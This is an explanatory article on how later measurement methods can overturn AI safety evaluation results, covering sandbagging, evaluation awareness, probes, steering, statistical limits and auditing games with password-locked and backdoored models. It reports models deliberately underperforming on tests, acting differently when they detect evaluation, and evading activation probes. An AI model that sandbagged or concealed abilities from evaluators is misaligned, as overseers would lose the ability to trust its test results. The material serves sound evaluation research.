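# Whether AI Safety Evaluation Results Can Be Overturned by Later Measurement Methods

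## What a safety evaluation concludes and how it can be overturned

A safety evaluation tests whether an AI model could cause serious harm, and whether it would. Most of these models are large language models, programs that produce text and can also run code, browse the web and send messages once developers connect them to tools. Developers test their own models before release, and outside bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also test some of them. The results help companies and governments decide whether to release a model and under what restrictions.

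Safety evaluation methods are new and change quickly, so an unchanged model that passed every available test one year may face a better test the next. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from before February 2025, describes an independent evaluation as a snapshot of a system and the science as too new to certify that a system is safe. It therefore matters exactly what an evaluation concluded and what later findings would count against it.

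### From outputs to a conclusion

Nearly all evaluations in use are behavioural, meaning that evaluators write tasks, run the model on them and judge it only by its outputs and actions. At AISI, the scoring is done by human experts or by a second language model that follows a rubric from domain experts, and staff check the automatic grades against human ones. A score means little on its own, so AISI compares it with the scores of people or other models.

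In the last step, evaluators draw a safety conclusion from the score. This conclusion goes beyond what they observed, because it covers many more tasks than they tested. AISI found that a model's performance can vary greatly between areas of cybersecurity, so evaluators cannot infer from a low score in one area how much the model could help an attacker in another.

Questionnaires, which describe a situation to a model and ask what it would do, show most clearly how much the last step can assume. In *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) argue that questionnaires assume the answers carry over to the same model when it acts through tools, and across the situations it will meet in use. One of their examples asks a model whether it would secretly copy itself to avoid replacement. A working agent would meet that choice, if at all,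 in an email about a software update, alongside unrelated material such as lunch plans and a fire safety policy. They concede that whether answers carry over is still an open empirical question.

### Three kinds of conclusion

Some audits conclude that a model cannot do something. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young define a capability roughly as what a model would usually succeed at if it tried, so a model that doesn't try can fail a test of something it can do. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) separates competence, which is having a capability, from performance, which is showing it. A test records performance, so the conclusion that a model cannot do X also assumes that the model would have done X in the test if it could.

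Other audits conclude that a model tends not to do something. This is a claim about the model's propensity, or behavioural tendency, and it can be true even if the model is capable of the act. *PropensityBench* (2025) compared models' harmful propensities with their general capability and found the two only weakly related, so evidence about one is poor evidence about the other. They also need different tests, because evaluators measure capability by looking for a model's best performance, and a tendency has no best value to aim for. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Tidler, Prunty and colleagues, 2026) models a propensity as having an "ideal band", with failures on both sides of it.

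An audit may also conclude that a model's safeguards hold under attack. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests and put filters around them. Attackers try to get past these safeguards with jailbreaks (prompts written to defeat a safeguard) or by retraining the model. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code through which developers can comply with the EU's AI Act, asks signatories to test their safeguards against both kinds of attack. The conclusion covers only the attacks that evaluators tried, so it is probably the quickest of the three to go out of date.

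### How evaluators look for more

**Elicitation** is the use of prompting, tools, repeated attempts or training to bring out what a model can do. AISI rewrites prompts, adjusts settings such as the randomness of the output, trains the model further on relevant tasks, breaks its safeguards, and builds scaffolding, which is software around the model that gives it tools or queries it repeatedly. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites work by METR, a non-profit evaluator, in which changing the elicitation on certain agent tasks affected results far more than changing the model version did. The paper argues that a capability claim that omits how the model was elicited is "really just a claim about a testing configuration". Evaluators can also overestimate a model if they tune their prompts on the same tasks that they later score.

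**Sandbagging** is performing below true capability on an evaluation. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) distinguishes two sources of it. Developers can induce it, for instance by training a model to show a skill only after a password, or it can arise from what the model itself has learned. *Limitations*, from a textbook by the French AI safety centre CeSIA, reports experiments in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and OpenAI's o1 deliberately did badly at arithmetic after researchers told them in the prompt that a high score would lead to the removal of skills. The result shows that these models could sandbag, but it is much weaker evidence of how often they would do so without being told of such a consequence.

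**Evaluation awareness** is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It is verbalised if the model writes this in its reasoning or answer, and unverbalised if only the model's internals suggest it. Even verbalised awareness requires care to identify. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) uses a judge model to classify these remarks by whether the tested model thinks it is in a capability test, a safety test, both, or an unspecified test. It instructs the judge not to treat a refusal or reasoning about safety rules alone as a sign of awareness. Evaluation awareness also differs from sandbagging, since a model may recognise a test and still behave as it would elsewhere.

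A language model splits text into tokens, which are roughly pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a vector (a long list of numbers) for each token, called an **activation**. Activations can carry information about the text that never reaches the output. Methods that read or change activations are called interpretability methods, and they require more access to the model than a chat window provides. The European Commission has signatories give evaluation teams access to activations where appropriate.

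A **probe** is a simple classifier that researchers train to detect one property from a model's activations. They might record activations on a few hundred test transcripts and as many transcripts of real use, then find the weighting of those activations that best separates the two groups. The probe can then score a new transcript. A high score suggests that the activations contain the information "this is a test", but the probe may instead have learned to detect something that accompanied tests in its training examples, such as their layout. Even if the activations do contain that information, it may not affect what the model does.

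**Steering** tests whether a concept affects a model's behaviour. Researchers take a vector that corresponds to the concept, often the average difference between activations on texts with the concept and texts without it. While the model runs, they add the vector to its activations to strengthen the concept, or subtract it to weaken the concept. If the behaviour shifts, the concept probably plays some causal part in it, although strong steering can also disrupt much else. A related technique is to switch off parts of the model. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* disabled selected attention heads, which move information between tokens. The sandbagging models then scored higher, while performance in the honest condition barely changed.

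### Rebutting and undercutting defeaters

Reasoning from tests to a safety conclusion is what philosophers call defeasible, which means that the evidence makes the conclusion reasonable but further evidence may later require us to withdraw it. In *Defeasible Reasoning*, the philosopher John Pollock uses the example of someone who has seen many swans, all white, and infers that all swans are white. This person then sees a black swan in Australia and has to give up the conclusion, but the earlier observations are still correct.

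Pollock calls the black swan a rebutting defeater, a reason to think that the conclusion is false. An undercutting defeater removes the support for a conclusion but leaves open whether it is true. In Pollock's example, an ornithologist, Herbert, reports that not all swans are white, and then a reliable acquaintance, Simon, calls Herbert incompetent. Simon's remark is no reason to think that all swans are white, since Herbert may have been right by accident, but Herbert's report no longer supports the claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* describes an undercutter as a reason to doubt that the usual relationship between premises and conclusion holds in a given case.

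In a hypothetical audit, an auditor connects a model to a simulated office with email, shared files and a payment system, and assigns it 1,000 tasks drawn at random from the kind of work customers will give it. The auditor finds no harmful actions. If the model acted harmfully at a fixed rate *p* per task, the chance of 1,000 clean runs would be (1 − *p*)^1000, which drops below 5% once *p* exceeds about 0.3%. The auditor therefore concludes with 95% confidence that the model acts harmfully in fewer than about 0.3% of office tasks. A model with a true rate of 0.01% would pass this audit about nine times in ten, but would still commit about a hundred harmful actions in a million tasks.

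Suppose that a year later, with the model and its use unchanged, researchers find a way to make simulated offices far more realistic, run 1,000 fresh tasks of the same kind, and count 40 harmful actions. This result is a rebutting defeater because a rate near 4% is incompatible with a ceiling of 0.3%. The auditor should replace the old conclusion with a new figure. If the researchers had instead searched for tasks on which the model misbehaves, 40 harmful actions would refute the claim that it never takes such actions but leave the estimate for ordinary work roughly unchanged.

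Suppose instead that the new finding comes from a probe. The researchers replay the original 1,000 runs, and the probe indicates evaluation awareness in 930 of them, but almost never in records of real use. Nobody has observed a harmful action. The finding is an undercutting defeater, because it gives a reason to doubt that clean behaviour in the test is good evidence of clean behaviour outside it. If the auditor sets the 930 runs aside, the other 70 support only a ceiling of about 4.2%, and even that figure is not fully justified, because those 70 tasks are no longer a random sample. The finding weakens the original conclusion, which may still be true.

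In Pollock's account, a defeated conclusion is restored once something defeats the argument against it. If the probe responds to the layout of the test transcripts, the old result regains its support. The researchers could also use steering to suppress the model's recognition of the test and repeat the 1,000 tasks. A second count of 0 would restore much of the conclusion's support. A count of 25 would weaken it further, though a critic could fairly object that the steered model is not the model on sale. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) treats a model with added noise as a different agent from the original, and gives this as the reason noise can expose what no behavioural test of the unchanged model can.

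Pollock also observes that rebutting defeat, unlike undercutting defeat, is symmetrical. In the rebutting case, the 1,000 clean runs and the 40 harmful actions count against each other, and someone has to find out what differed between the two tests before trusting either. In the undercutting case, the clean runs don't count against the probe's finding, because that finding puts their relevance in doubt.

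### Four reasons a result may change

Someone may have altered the model, for instance by training it further. The old conclusion remains true of the version the auditor tested, and the mistake would be to apply it to the new one. Pollock describes a person who reads one clock, turns around, reads another and reports that they agree, assuming that the first has not jumped in the meantime. A developer who relies on March's audit for June's model makes the same kind of assumption with less justification.

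Someone may also have put the model to a new use. For example, a model that answered questions in a chat window may now operate a payment system with the same weights (the numbers set during training), and the tests did not cover that use.

A result can also be overturned because the old test had an error, such as a bug in the grading code or test questions that had leaked into the training data. The result never had the support it seemed to have, and a careful reviewer could have discovered this at publication with the tools available then.

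The last of the four reasons is that a new method detects more than the old one. The conclusion then loses support even though the auditor made no mistake and the model and its use haven't changed. This is the hardest reason to plan for, because more care with the old method wouldn't have prevented it. The European Commission lists material improvements in evaluation methods among the grounds for updating a developer's risk report, separately from changes to the model or its use.

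Some changes can be classed either as better elicitation or as a change of use. GPT-4 at first seemed unable to play Minecraft, until researchers on the Voyager project built scaffolding that let it play. For an auditor who wants to know what GPT-4 can do, the scaffolding is a better elicitation method. If a company sells GPT-4 with the scaffolding attached, it is a change of use. Whether the old result was wrong depends on whether the auditor meant "cannot" to apply only to the bare model or also to the model with any tools that somebody might build.

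### Why "it did X" is harder to overturn than "it never did X"

One verified transcript of a model breaking into a server shows that the model can break into that kind of server, and no later method will overturn that finding. According to CeSIA, evaluations can confirm that a capability is present but cannot prove that it is absent. There are formal proofs of this limit for some hidden properties.

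An auditor who concludes that a model lacks a capability must assume that the tests would have revealed it if it existed. A finding that the model has the capability doesn't need this assumption. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an everyday example of the same reasoning, in which a person infers that they have no sister because they would know if they had one. Every advance in elicitation tests the auditor's assumption, as does every sign of sandbagging. The inference can still be good, but its strength depends on how hard the auditor looked. AISI says its own elicitation has a long way to go before it could claim to match what a well-motivated actor could achieve.

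Positive findings are sometimes overturned, mostly because of errors in the test. The grader may have accepted a wrong answer, or the model may have memorised the solution. Positive findings are also easier to overturn when they concern propensity. Suppose a model deletes a company's records in a simulated office, and a probe later suggests that it had recognised the simulation. The model would still have deleted the simulated records, but that would be weaker evidence that it would delete real ones.

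## What theory says behavioural tests cannot rule out

A model can pass every test and still fail in use, either because a rare failure happened not to come up or because the test could not have shown it. More runs reduce the chance of missing a rare failure, which elementary statistics deals with. They don't help when the test cannot show the failure, and several papers from 2026 offer proofs about this limit.

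### Zero failures in *n* runs

The office audit's ceiling of 0.3% after 1,000 clean runs is one case of a general rule. If the runs are independent, the ceiling after *n* clean runs is the failure rate *p* that solves this equation:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. After *n* runs without a failure, the auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

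If customers use the audited model ten million times, a failure rate at the 0.3% ceiling would produce 30,000 harmful actions. The true number could be zero, but the audit cannot rule out 30,000. To lower the ceiling to one expected harmful action in ten million uses, the auditor would need about 30 million runs without a failure.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies similar arithmetic to safety benchmarks. It compares two hypotheses, a certain harm rate and half that rate, and calculates how far a clean result, one with no harmful outputs, should shift the odds between them. For a harm rate of 1%, 138 clean prompts halve the odds on the higher rate and 457 cut them to a tenth. For a rate of 0.1%, 520 clean prompts (the size of AdvBench, a public benchmark) reduce the odds only to 77% of their original value. With a budget of 100,000 prompts, an evaluator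 cannot halve the odds if the rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000, which is about 140 harmful outputs in ten million uses. Kaur found eight evaluation suites adequate for common harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

Benchmarks can still provide evidence about how often a harm occurs. For a harm with a 1% rate, a clean result on 520 prompts is 1.4 times as much evidence as a single observed harm, because a model with that rate would probably have produced at least one harmful output. But these figures all concern the rate under one procedure. Kaur finds that a clean result is almost as probable when some form of elicitation could make the model produce the harmful output as when none could.

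The 3/*n* bound assumes that the grader detects every failure. If the grader in the office audit detects only one harmful action in ten, a thousand clean runs limit the rate of detectable harmful actions to 0.3%, but the rate of all harmful actions only to 3%. If the grader can't detect a certain kind of harmful action at all, there is no limit on the rate of that kind, however many clean runs there are. The bound also assumes that the model behaves in the test as it would in use, which evaluation awareness puts in doubt.

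### Different models that give the same evidence

*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) states this problem as a theorem. An evaluation regime is a finite testing protocol, such as a benchmark. It allows a finite set of interaction histories, which are sequences of inputs and replies. A hypothesis about the model specifies how it would behave in every possible history, including those the test never reaches. The indistinguishability set contains every hypothesis that, under that regime, would produce the same evidence with the same probabilities as the true one.

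The theorem has three assumptions:

- The evaluator observes behaviour only on the finite set of histories.
- The model may adjust its behaviour to a signal that correlates with being evaluated, such as the wording of its instructions.
- Two hypotheses exist that agree on every tested history and diverge on some others.

Under these assumptions, no behavioural test in that regime can establish which of the two hypotheses is true.

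A behavioural test cannot distinguish two hypotheses about a model if they agree on how it replies after every tested history. The probability of a transcript is the product, over all steps, of the chance that the evaluator sends a given input and the chance that the model gives a given reply. These chances are the same under both hypotheses, so each transcript is equally probable under both, and so is any score computed from transcripts. Repeating the test only produces more draws from the same distribution.

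One can fairly object that the proof assumes most of what it concludes, since it starts from a pair of hypotheses that the test cannot separate. The proof doesn't use the assumption about signals, but that assumption explains how such a pair could arise in practice and why the hypotheses might differ a lot.

The theorem does little to weaken the rule of three when no signal marks the test tasks. Suppose the auditor draws 1,000 tasks at random from real use, and nothing distinguishes them from the rest. A model that misbehaves on 5% of tasks cannot limit its misbehaviour to the untested ones, so its chance of a clean audit is less than one in 10^22. After a clean audit, the auditor still can't identify the exact hypothesis, but can be confident that the true one involves few failures. This reasoning fails if a cue separates test tasks from real ones, because the model can then behave well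 on every test task and still cause harm on many real ones.

Santos-Grueiro gives a numerical illustration with simulated agents that cross a grid containing lava. One agent avoided the lava consistently, and another avoided it only when a certain cue was present. Across 100,000 test episodes, all with the cue, the first agent failed 0.009% of the time and the second 0.008%. With the cue present only half the time, the rates were 0.024% and 48.4%.

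Santos-Grueiro also produced a small language model that followed one policy when its instructions announced an evaluation and another when they announced deployment, without error on unseen prompts. This shows that such models can exist, but not that they are hard to catch, because when the announcements were reworded, the model gave the intended response in only 15.9% of cases and no valid response in two-thirds of cases.

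### How much difference a cue allows

A cue may be weak, and a weak cue leaves less room for a model to behave differently in tests. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel*, puts a limit on this. The paper uses "regime leakage" for cues that distinguish evaluation from deployment, and derives

gap ≤ *B* × √(2*I*)

Here the gap is the difference between the expected harm per action in tests and in use, and *B* is the greatest harm a single action can do. *I* is the mutual information between what the model observes and whether it is being tested. It is zero if the observations give no information about whether the model is being tested. If tests and real use are equally likely beforehand and the observations show for certain which one it is, *I* is about 0.69 in natural-logarithm units.

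If we count a harmful action as 1 and any other as 0, the gap is the difference between two failure rates. If a cue lets a model guess correctly 55% of the time whether it is in a test, *I* is about 0.005, and the formula allows the two failure rates to differ by up to ten percentage points. To guarantee a difference below 0.3 percentage points, the size of the office audit's ceiling, the cue would have to let the model guess correctly no more than about 50.15% of the time. With a perfect cue, the formula gives 1.18, which exceeds the largest possible gap of 1 and so sets no limit.

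This formula would be hard to use in an actual audit. Santos-Grueiro notes that nobody can generally compute *I* for long interactions. The formula also requires that an action be equally harmful in both settings, but deleting simulated records harms nobody. It gives only an upper limit, so the actual gap may be zero. The formula does explain why adding more varied or hostile test cases may not be enough. They show evaluators a wider range of behaviour, but they may carry the same cues.

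### Evaluators that notice less than the model does

An evaluator can also miss something present in the test itself. *What Lies Beyond Perception* analyses this by giving the model and the evaluator each a partition, which divides all possible inputs into cells. An agent cannot tell apart two inputs in the same cell. The model's partition refines the evaluator's if each of the model's cells lies inside one of the evaluator's, so that the model can make every distinction the evaluator can, and perhaps others. Often neither partition refines the other, because each agent notices something the other misses. The theory's one axiom is that an agent's reply depends only on what it perceives of the input, so the agent must reply the same way to all inputs in one of its cells.

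Take four short computer programs as the inputs: a safe sorting program, a sorting program with a security flaw, a safe search program, and a search program with a security flaw. The evaluator sends each program and accepts any reply that it cannot tell apart from what it sent, which the paper calls an echo test. The first evaluator can tell only whether a program sorts or searches, so it has two cells of two programs each. A later evaluator also notices the flaws and separates all four. Four models take the test:

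| Model | What it can tell apart | Its replies to the four programs, in order | Passes, first evaluator | Passes, later evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | All four programs | Safe sort, flawed sort, safe search, flawed search | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Concealing | All four programs | Safe sort, safe sort, safe search, safe search | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Limited | Sorting from searching | Safe sort, safe sort, safe search, safe search | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
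| Undiscerning | Nothing | Safe sort every time | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |

The concealing model is an example of what the paper calls emulation from above. A model whose partition refines the evaluator's can always work out which of the evaluator's cells an input belongs to, and reply as if it perceived nothing more. Let *P_A*(*s*) be what the evaluator perceives of input *s*, and *P_B*(*s*) what the model perceives. Refinement guarantees a function *h* such that *P_A*(*s*) = *h*(*P_B*(*s*)). If a weaker model perceives only what the evaluator does, its reply is some function *E* of *P_A*(*s*). The stronger model can give the same reply by computing *E*(*h*(*P_B*(*s*))), so no record of its outputs would distinguish it from the weaker model.

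An undiscerning model cannot reliably pass as a discerning one, and the paper calls this detection from below. The undiscerning model has to give the same reply to a sorting program and a search program, and no reply is acceptable for both, so it fails as soon as the evaluator tries one of each. If it replies at random instead, its chance of passing on both is at most one in four, or one in 1,024 if the evaluator tries each program five times. The guarantee depends on the evaluator trying a pair that the model confuses. This is easy with four inputs, but nobody can try every input to a language model, and the paper does not estimate how many tries it would take to find such a pair.

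A model that passes the first evaluator's test on every input can therefore at least tell sorting from searching. Passing puts no upper limit on what the model can distinguish, because the candid, concealing and limited models all pass. After this test, an auditor could accurately report no sign that the model notices security flaws, but this evaluator could not have seen such a sign in any model.

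With the later evaluator, the candid model now passes on all four programs. If the auditor had concluded that this model could not distinguish flawed programs from safe ones, the new result rebuts that conclusion. This doesn't require a new test, because the model's original replies to flawed and safe programs already differed and the later evaluator could regrade them. The concealing and limited models both fail on the flawed programs with identical replies, so the later evaluator cannot tell which of them is hiding something.

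Treating failure itself as a sign of concealment would be a mistake, because under the first evaluator that rule would flag the undiscerning model, which is honest, and miss the concealing one. *What Lies Beyond Perception* therefore recommends that researchers also test any concealment detector on honestly weak models to count its false positives.

The paper also concludes that stronger elicitation cannot raise the minimum that a pass certifies, and only a sharper evaluator can. In the theory, a new prompt is just another input, and a model hiding an ability can respond to it as a model without that ability would. But the theorem does not cover fine-tuning, which, like adding noise, creates a different agent and may well expose an ability that no prompt would.

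### A certificate depends on its observer

Priami (2026) proves a similar result in *GenOS*, where the purpose is instead to decide when one component of an AI coding system can safely replace another. An observer here is a function that turns each execution of a program into a record. Observer *h*₂ refines observer *h*₁ if some function *r* recovers *h*₁'s record from *h*₂'s (*h*₁ = *r* ∘ *h*₂), which means the finer observer retains at least as much information. Priami proves that two programs that look the same to the finer observer also look the same to the coarser one, but the converse can fail. Using a finer observer can also increase the measured distance between two distributions of program behaviour, but cannot reduce it.

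Priami demonstrates this with six sorting programs, run on all 121 lists of up to four entries drawn from −1, 0 and 1. Three of the programs were equivalent when the observer recorded only the returned list. When the observer also recorded the state of the original list, one of the three differed because it had overwritten that list. In Priami's words, a certificate of equivalence based on the returned lists alone "remains valid only for the coarse question", which here is whether the programs return the same sorted list. It never justified replacing one program with another in a system that needs the original list later.

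A finer method of this kind can therefore overturn a broader conclusion that an auditor drew from an old result without overturning the result itself. But a newer method isn't always finer. In the office audit, a grader that reads the model's emails and files is finer than one that reads only the emails. A probe on the model's activations is not finer than either grader, because nobody can reconstruct the emails from its score. Used alone, it might miss a harmful email that the old grader would have caught. Using the probe together with the old test is finer than using the old test alone.

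*What Lies Beyond Perception* proves that adding a monitor to a group lets the group distinguish more inputs only if the new monitor separates a pair that none of the others can. Ten copies of the same grader can therefore distinguish no more inputs than one, although averaging their verdicts may reduce random errors.

### Why a probe cannot prove absence either

*What Lies Beyond Perception* shows that interpretability methods usually don't supply the missing maximum, even though they can detect differences that never reach the output. If a probe gives two inputs different scores, the model's activations for them must differ, but equal scores don't show that the activations are identical, because a probe can give different activations the same score.

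Most probes give the same score to many different activations. A linear probe multiplies each number in an activation by a weight and adds up the results. For example, a probe with weights of 1 and 0 scores the activations (1, 0) and (1, 5) both as 1, so it misses the difference between them. In an activation with 4,000 numbers, a linear probe responds to one direction and ignores any difference along the other 3,999. A null result proves that information is absent only if the probe loses none of the information in the activations it reads. Even then, the proof covers only those activations, since the model may hold the information in another layer.

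One experiment in *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* came close to showing this in practice. Santos-Grueiro trained models so that a probe on the final layer could no longer detect a given cue. For Qwen2.5-7B, the cue was whether the user posed as a scientist or a flat-earther, and the unwanted behaviour was agreeing with the flat-earther's false claim. The probe's accuracy fell to chance at about half the training pressure needed to stop the agreement. Between those two levels, the model still agreed with the flat-earther even though the probe could no longer tell the two kinds of user apart. Santos-Grueiro therefore treats a probe's failure as a sign that the information has become harder for that type of probe to extract, not as proof that it is gone.

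Reading activations can still help, because two models that match in every output may differ in how they produce it. Santos-Grueiro proposes internal access for this reason, but does not claim that current tools are reliable enough to verify a model's safety. A model may also have less control over its activations than over what it writes. Similarly, if a model writes in its reasoning that it only read a file, but a system log that it cannot alter records a deletion, an auditor who compares the two will notice the contradiction.

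*What Lies Beyond Perception* proves a general version of this. If an auditor checks sources of evidence against one another, a model that controls one source can use it to hide only distinctions that every other source misses, provided that the concealment doesn't affect the other sources. A probe counts as another source only to the extent that the model cannot shape the activations the probe reads.

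### How much weight the proofs can bear

These results show that hidden differences are possible, but not how likely a particular model is to have one. Suppose an auditor begins with 89% confidence that a model is safe, 10% that it would misbehave openly, even in a test, and 1% that it would behave well only in tests. A long clean test practically rules out the second hypothesis. The other two remain in the ratio 89 to 1, so the probability that the model is unsafe falls from 11% to about 1.1%. It stays there however long the test continues, since clean results are expected under both remaining hypotheses. This remaining risk depends on the auditor's initial estimate of 1%, which has to be based on other evidence.

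One argument for a low initial figure is that training tends to favour simple behaviour, and a policy that changes its behaviour on a cue is more complicated than one that doesn't. Santos-Grueiro responds that standard fine-tuning on about 1,500 examples was enough to make the small language model switch. This is good evidence that training can produce such behaviour, but much weaker evidence that training does so without being set up to, because those examples taught the model to switch.

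A model also needs some ability to conceal its strength. *What Lies Beyond Perception* proves that some way of replying would make a strong model look exactly like a weak one, but not that the strong model could find or compute it. The strong model would need to know how the weak one behaves, including its mistakes, on any input the evaluator might try. Even a poor imitation may go unnoticed, though, because evaluators can recognise it only if they know what a genuinely weak model would have done. How well current models can do this has to be tested in experiments such as the sandbagging auditing game, in which one team trains models to underperform and another tries to identify them.

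A model that replies to every input exactly as a harmless model would, in tests and in use, is as safe as the harmless one until somebody alters it. The danger is that a model does harm the evaluator can't detect, like the security flaws in the example, or misbehaves on inputs the evaluator did not try. To misbehave only on untried inputs, a model needs either a cue that a test is under way or a trigger so rare that random testing is likely to miss it.

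Finally, behavioural tests fail to set a maximum on a model's ability only when the model might not be cooperating. If the limited model was trying to match each program, its failures on the flawed programs show that it could not tell them from the safe ones. According to *What Lies Beyond Perception*, a safety case (a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe) must therefore assume cooperation if it relies on behavioural tests alone to show that a model lacks an ability. The proofs don't make that assumption unreasonable. The mere possibility that a model is concealing an ability applies equally to every model, so it gives no reason to withdraw any particular result. Evidence that a model held back on a specific test would be an undercutting defeater for that test's result.

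## Experiments on models with known hidden properties

When a new method contradicts an old result about a released model, researchers have no known answer to check them against. They can avoid this problem by training a hidden property into a model. They call these models "model organisms", after the mice and flies that biologists study in place of people. Because they know what the hidden property is, they can check whether the first result was correct and whether a later reversal was an improvement.

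The usual model organism for sandbagging is a password-locked model, which does badly on certain tasks unless its input contains a particular piece of text (the password). Researchers test the model with and without the password. The difference in scores measures how far the model underperforms and shows that it still has the ability. The low score alone wouldn't show whether training had hidden the ability or destroyed it.

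### An auditing game with five models

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) from AISI, FAR.AI and Anthropic used password-locked models in a contest between two small teams. A red team prepared five models, and a blue team had to estimate how likely each one was to be sandbagging, and on which tests.

Two of the models sandbagged. Cedar underperformed on many kinds of tasks, and Oak only on hacking exercises. The other three were honest, but the red team had made them look odd. Baobab used too many double negatives, Maple sometimes switched languages while reasoning, and Yew was a small model with extra layers that did nothing except make it appear larger. The blue team could compare all five with a small model it knew to be honest.

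The rules had to guarantee that it was known whether each model was sandbagging. A sandbagging model had to score at least ten percentage points higher on some test when it received its password. An honest model could score no more than five points below the model the red team had made it from. Taylor and colleagues needed the five-point rule because there is no reliable way to confirm that a model has lost an ability, so an "honest" model with lower scores might have learned to sandbag by accident. The red team left Baobab and Maple out of the hacking exercises because their scores there had dropped by about ten points.

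The blue team first had 160 person-hours, in which it could read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes that it had trained to detect deception. It then had another 80 person-hours, in which it could also fine-tune the models on up to 16 correct worked examples per test. Nobody told the team how it had done in between. Its estimates of the probability that each model was sandbagging were:

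| Model | Truth | After 160 hours | After 80 more hours, with training | Change in the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbags on many tasks | 25% | 96% | Wrong to right |
| Oak | Sandbags on hacking exercises | 93% | 49% | Right to wrong |
| Maple | Honest | 91% | 49% | Wrong to right |
| Baobab | Honest | 92% | 92% | Still wrong |
| Yew | Honest | 95% | 95% | Still wrong |

The blue team was therefore right about one of the five models, and later about two. It would have been right about three if it had called every model honest. After the first phase, it wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". The percentages probably overstate how sure the team was, because to win it had to give each sandbagging model at least 90%.

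The second method reversed three verdicts, one of them wrongly. The blue team had suspected Oak because it kept failing at hacking exercises in strange ways and improved by eight points under some prompts. In the second phase, the team ran out of time to train Oak on a hacking exercise, so it used reasoning and programming examples instead, saw no improvement on hacking, and lowered its estimate. After the game, Taylor and colleagues fine-tuned Oak on one correct hacking demonstration, and its hacking score rose by 35 points. They believe this would have convinced the blue team, although by then they knew what to test for.

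The new method was better than the old one, but its null result came from tasks where there was nothing to find, so it should not have counted against the earlier evidence about hacking. An auditor could easily make the same mistake with a released model.

### A correct probe that the team didn't trust

Most of the blue team's errors in the first phase came from prompting. The team tried worked examples and sixteen other prompts, including Bible verses and instructions to do badly, assuming that only a sandbagging model would improve much. Honest models often improved as much as sandbagging models, and Cedar improved less than Yew.

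The deception probes did better, giving Cedar clearly raised scores across many tests. No other model had raised scores so consistently. Taylor and colleagues conclude that the team would have made somewhat better predictions if it had relied on the probes. The team gave them little weight because it could not tell what they had learned to detect. It had good reason to doubt them, because they reacted to double negatives in Baobab and Oak and also gave Maple high scores. The Maple effect disappeared when the researchers later compared its scores with those from a larger set of ordinary conversations.

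The team had one useful check, which was to instruct each model to underperform by varying amounts and see whether the probe's score rose as the model's performance fell. On Oak it didn't, so the team disregarded that probe, and later analysis confirmed that the probe could not distinguish Oak sandbagging from Oak with its password. Cedar's probe was good, but the check did not give the team enough confidence to act on it. The team recommended Cedar for release even though it already had the probe's finding, which undermined Cedar's low test scores. A new method can overturn an old result only once auditors have grounds to trust it, and establishing those grounds may take longer than making the finding.

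### Removing sandbagging without detecting it

Fine-tuning on a single correct demonstration restored full performance in both sandbagging models when the demonstration came from the test on which the model was holding back. It also raised the scores of some honest models. Baobab gained ten points on very hard science questions, and the small comparison model gained ten points on a reasoning test. Most of the models became almost perfect at tic-tac-toe because the opponent always made the same moves and the demonstration showed how to win against those moves.

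The conclusion an auditor can draw from such a rise depends on the question. Suppose a model scores 40% on a hacking test and the auditor reports that it lacks the skill to be dangerous. If one demonstration then raises the score to 75%, the new score rebuts the report, whether or not the model had been sandbagging. For this purpose, the auditor only needs to remove any sandbagging, not detect it. The auditor mainly needs to rule out that the demonstration taught the model the answer, as it did in tic-tac-toe.

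The same rise is weak evidence that the model was concealing an ability, since honest models' scores rise too. The size of the rise doesn't settle the question either. Oak gained 35 points from the demonstration but only 13 from its password, so most of the gain came from something other than ending the sandbagging. This is why Taylor and colleagues found sandbagging harder to detect than to remove, and why they advise developers to train on the test's own tasks in the short term without waiting for a reliable detector. Removing sandbagging corrects the capability estimate but doesn't show whether the model's other results can be trusted, so they still want better detection.

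These results agree with *What Lies Beyond Perception*, which describes a limit on stronger elicitation that applies to prompts but not to fine-tuning. Every prompt the team tried on Cedar failed, but training worked. "Eliciting harder does not help" is therefore a fair summary only for prompts, at least with password-locked models.

Not all training helped, however. When the blue team trained the models to stop refusing requests, no model improved and most got worse. Training on one test raised Cedar's scores on others but did not improve Oak's hacking. After the game, Taylor and colleagues also tried to expose sandbagging by adding random noise to the models' weights. At the best noise level, accuracy rose by an average of about 9% of its original value on tasks where a model was sandbagging and about 4% where it wasn't. The difference is probably real (*p* = 0.018), but it is too small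 and irregular to show whether a particular model is sandbagging.

Training also needs a correct demonstration, and for open-ended work such as research there may not be one.

### Refusals that a small push can reverse

A conclusion about safeguards can fail in a similar way. In *When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails*, Jiang, Gjølbye and colleagues (2026) started with three small models that refuse most harmful requests: Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 2.5 3B. They made an altered version of each that refuses in ordinary use but complies when someone adds a certain small vector to its activations at one middle layer. They then audited both versions of each model identically.

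Two of the audits only observed the models. One assessed their replies to harmful and harmless requests. The other used a fixed probe, trained on the original model to distinguish refusals from compliant answers. The probe worked almost perfectly on both versions, and its average scores for the two differed by at most 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1. Neither audit gave a consistent reason to prefer the original.

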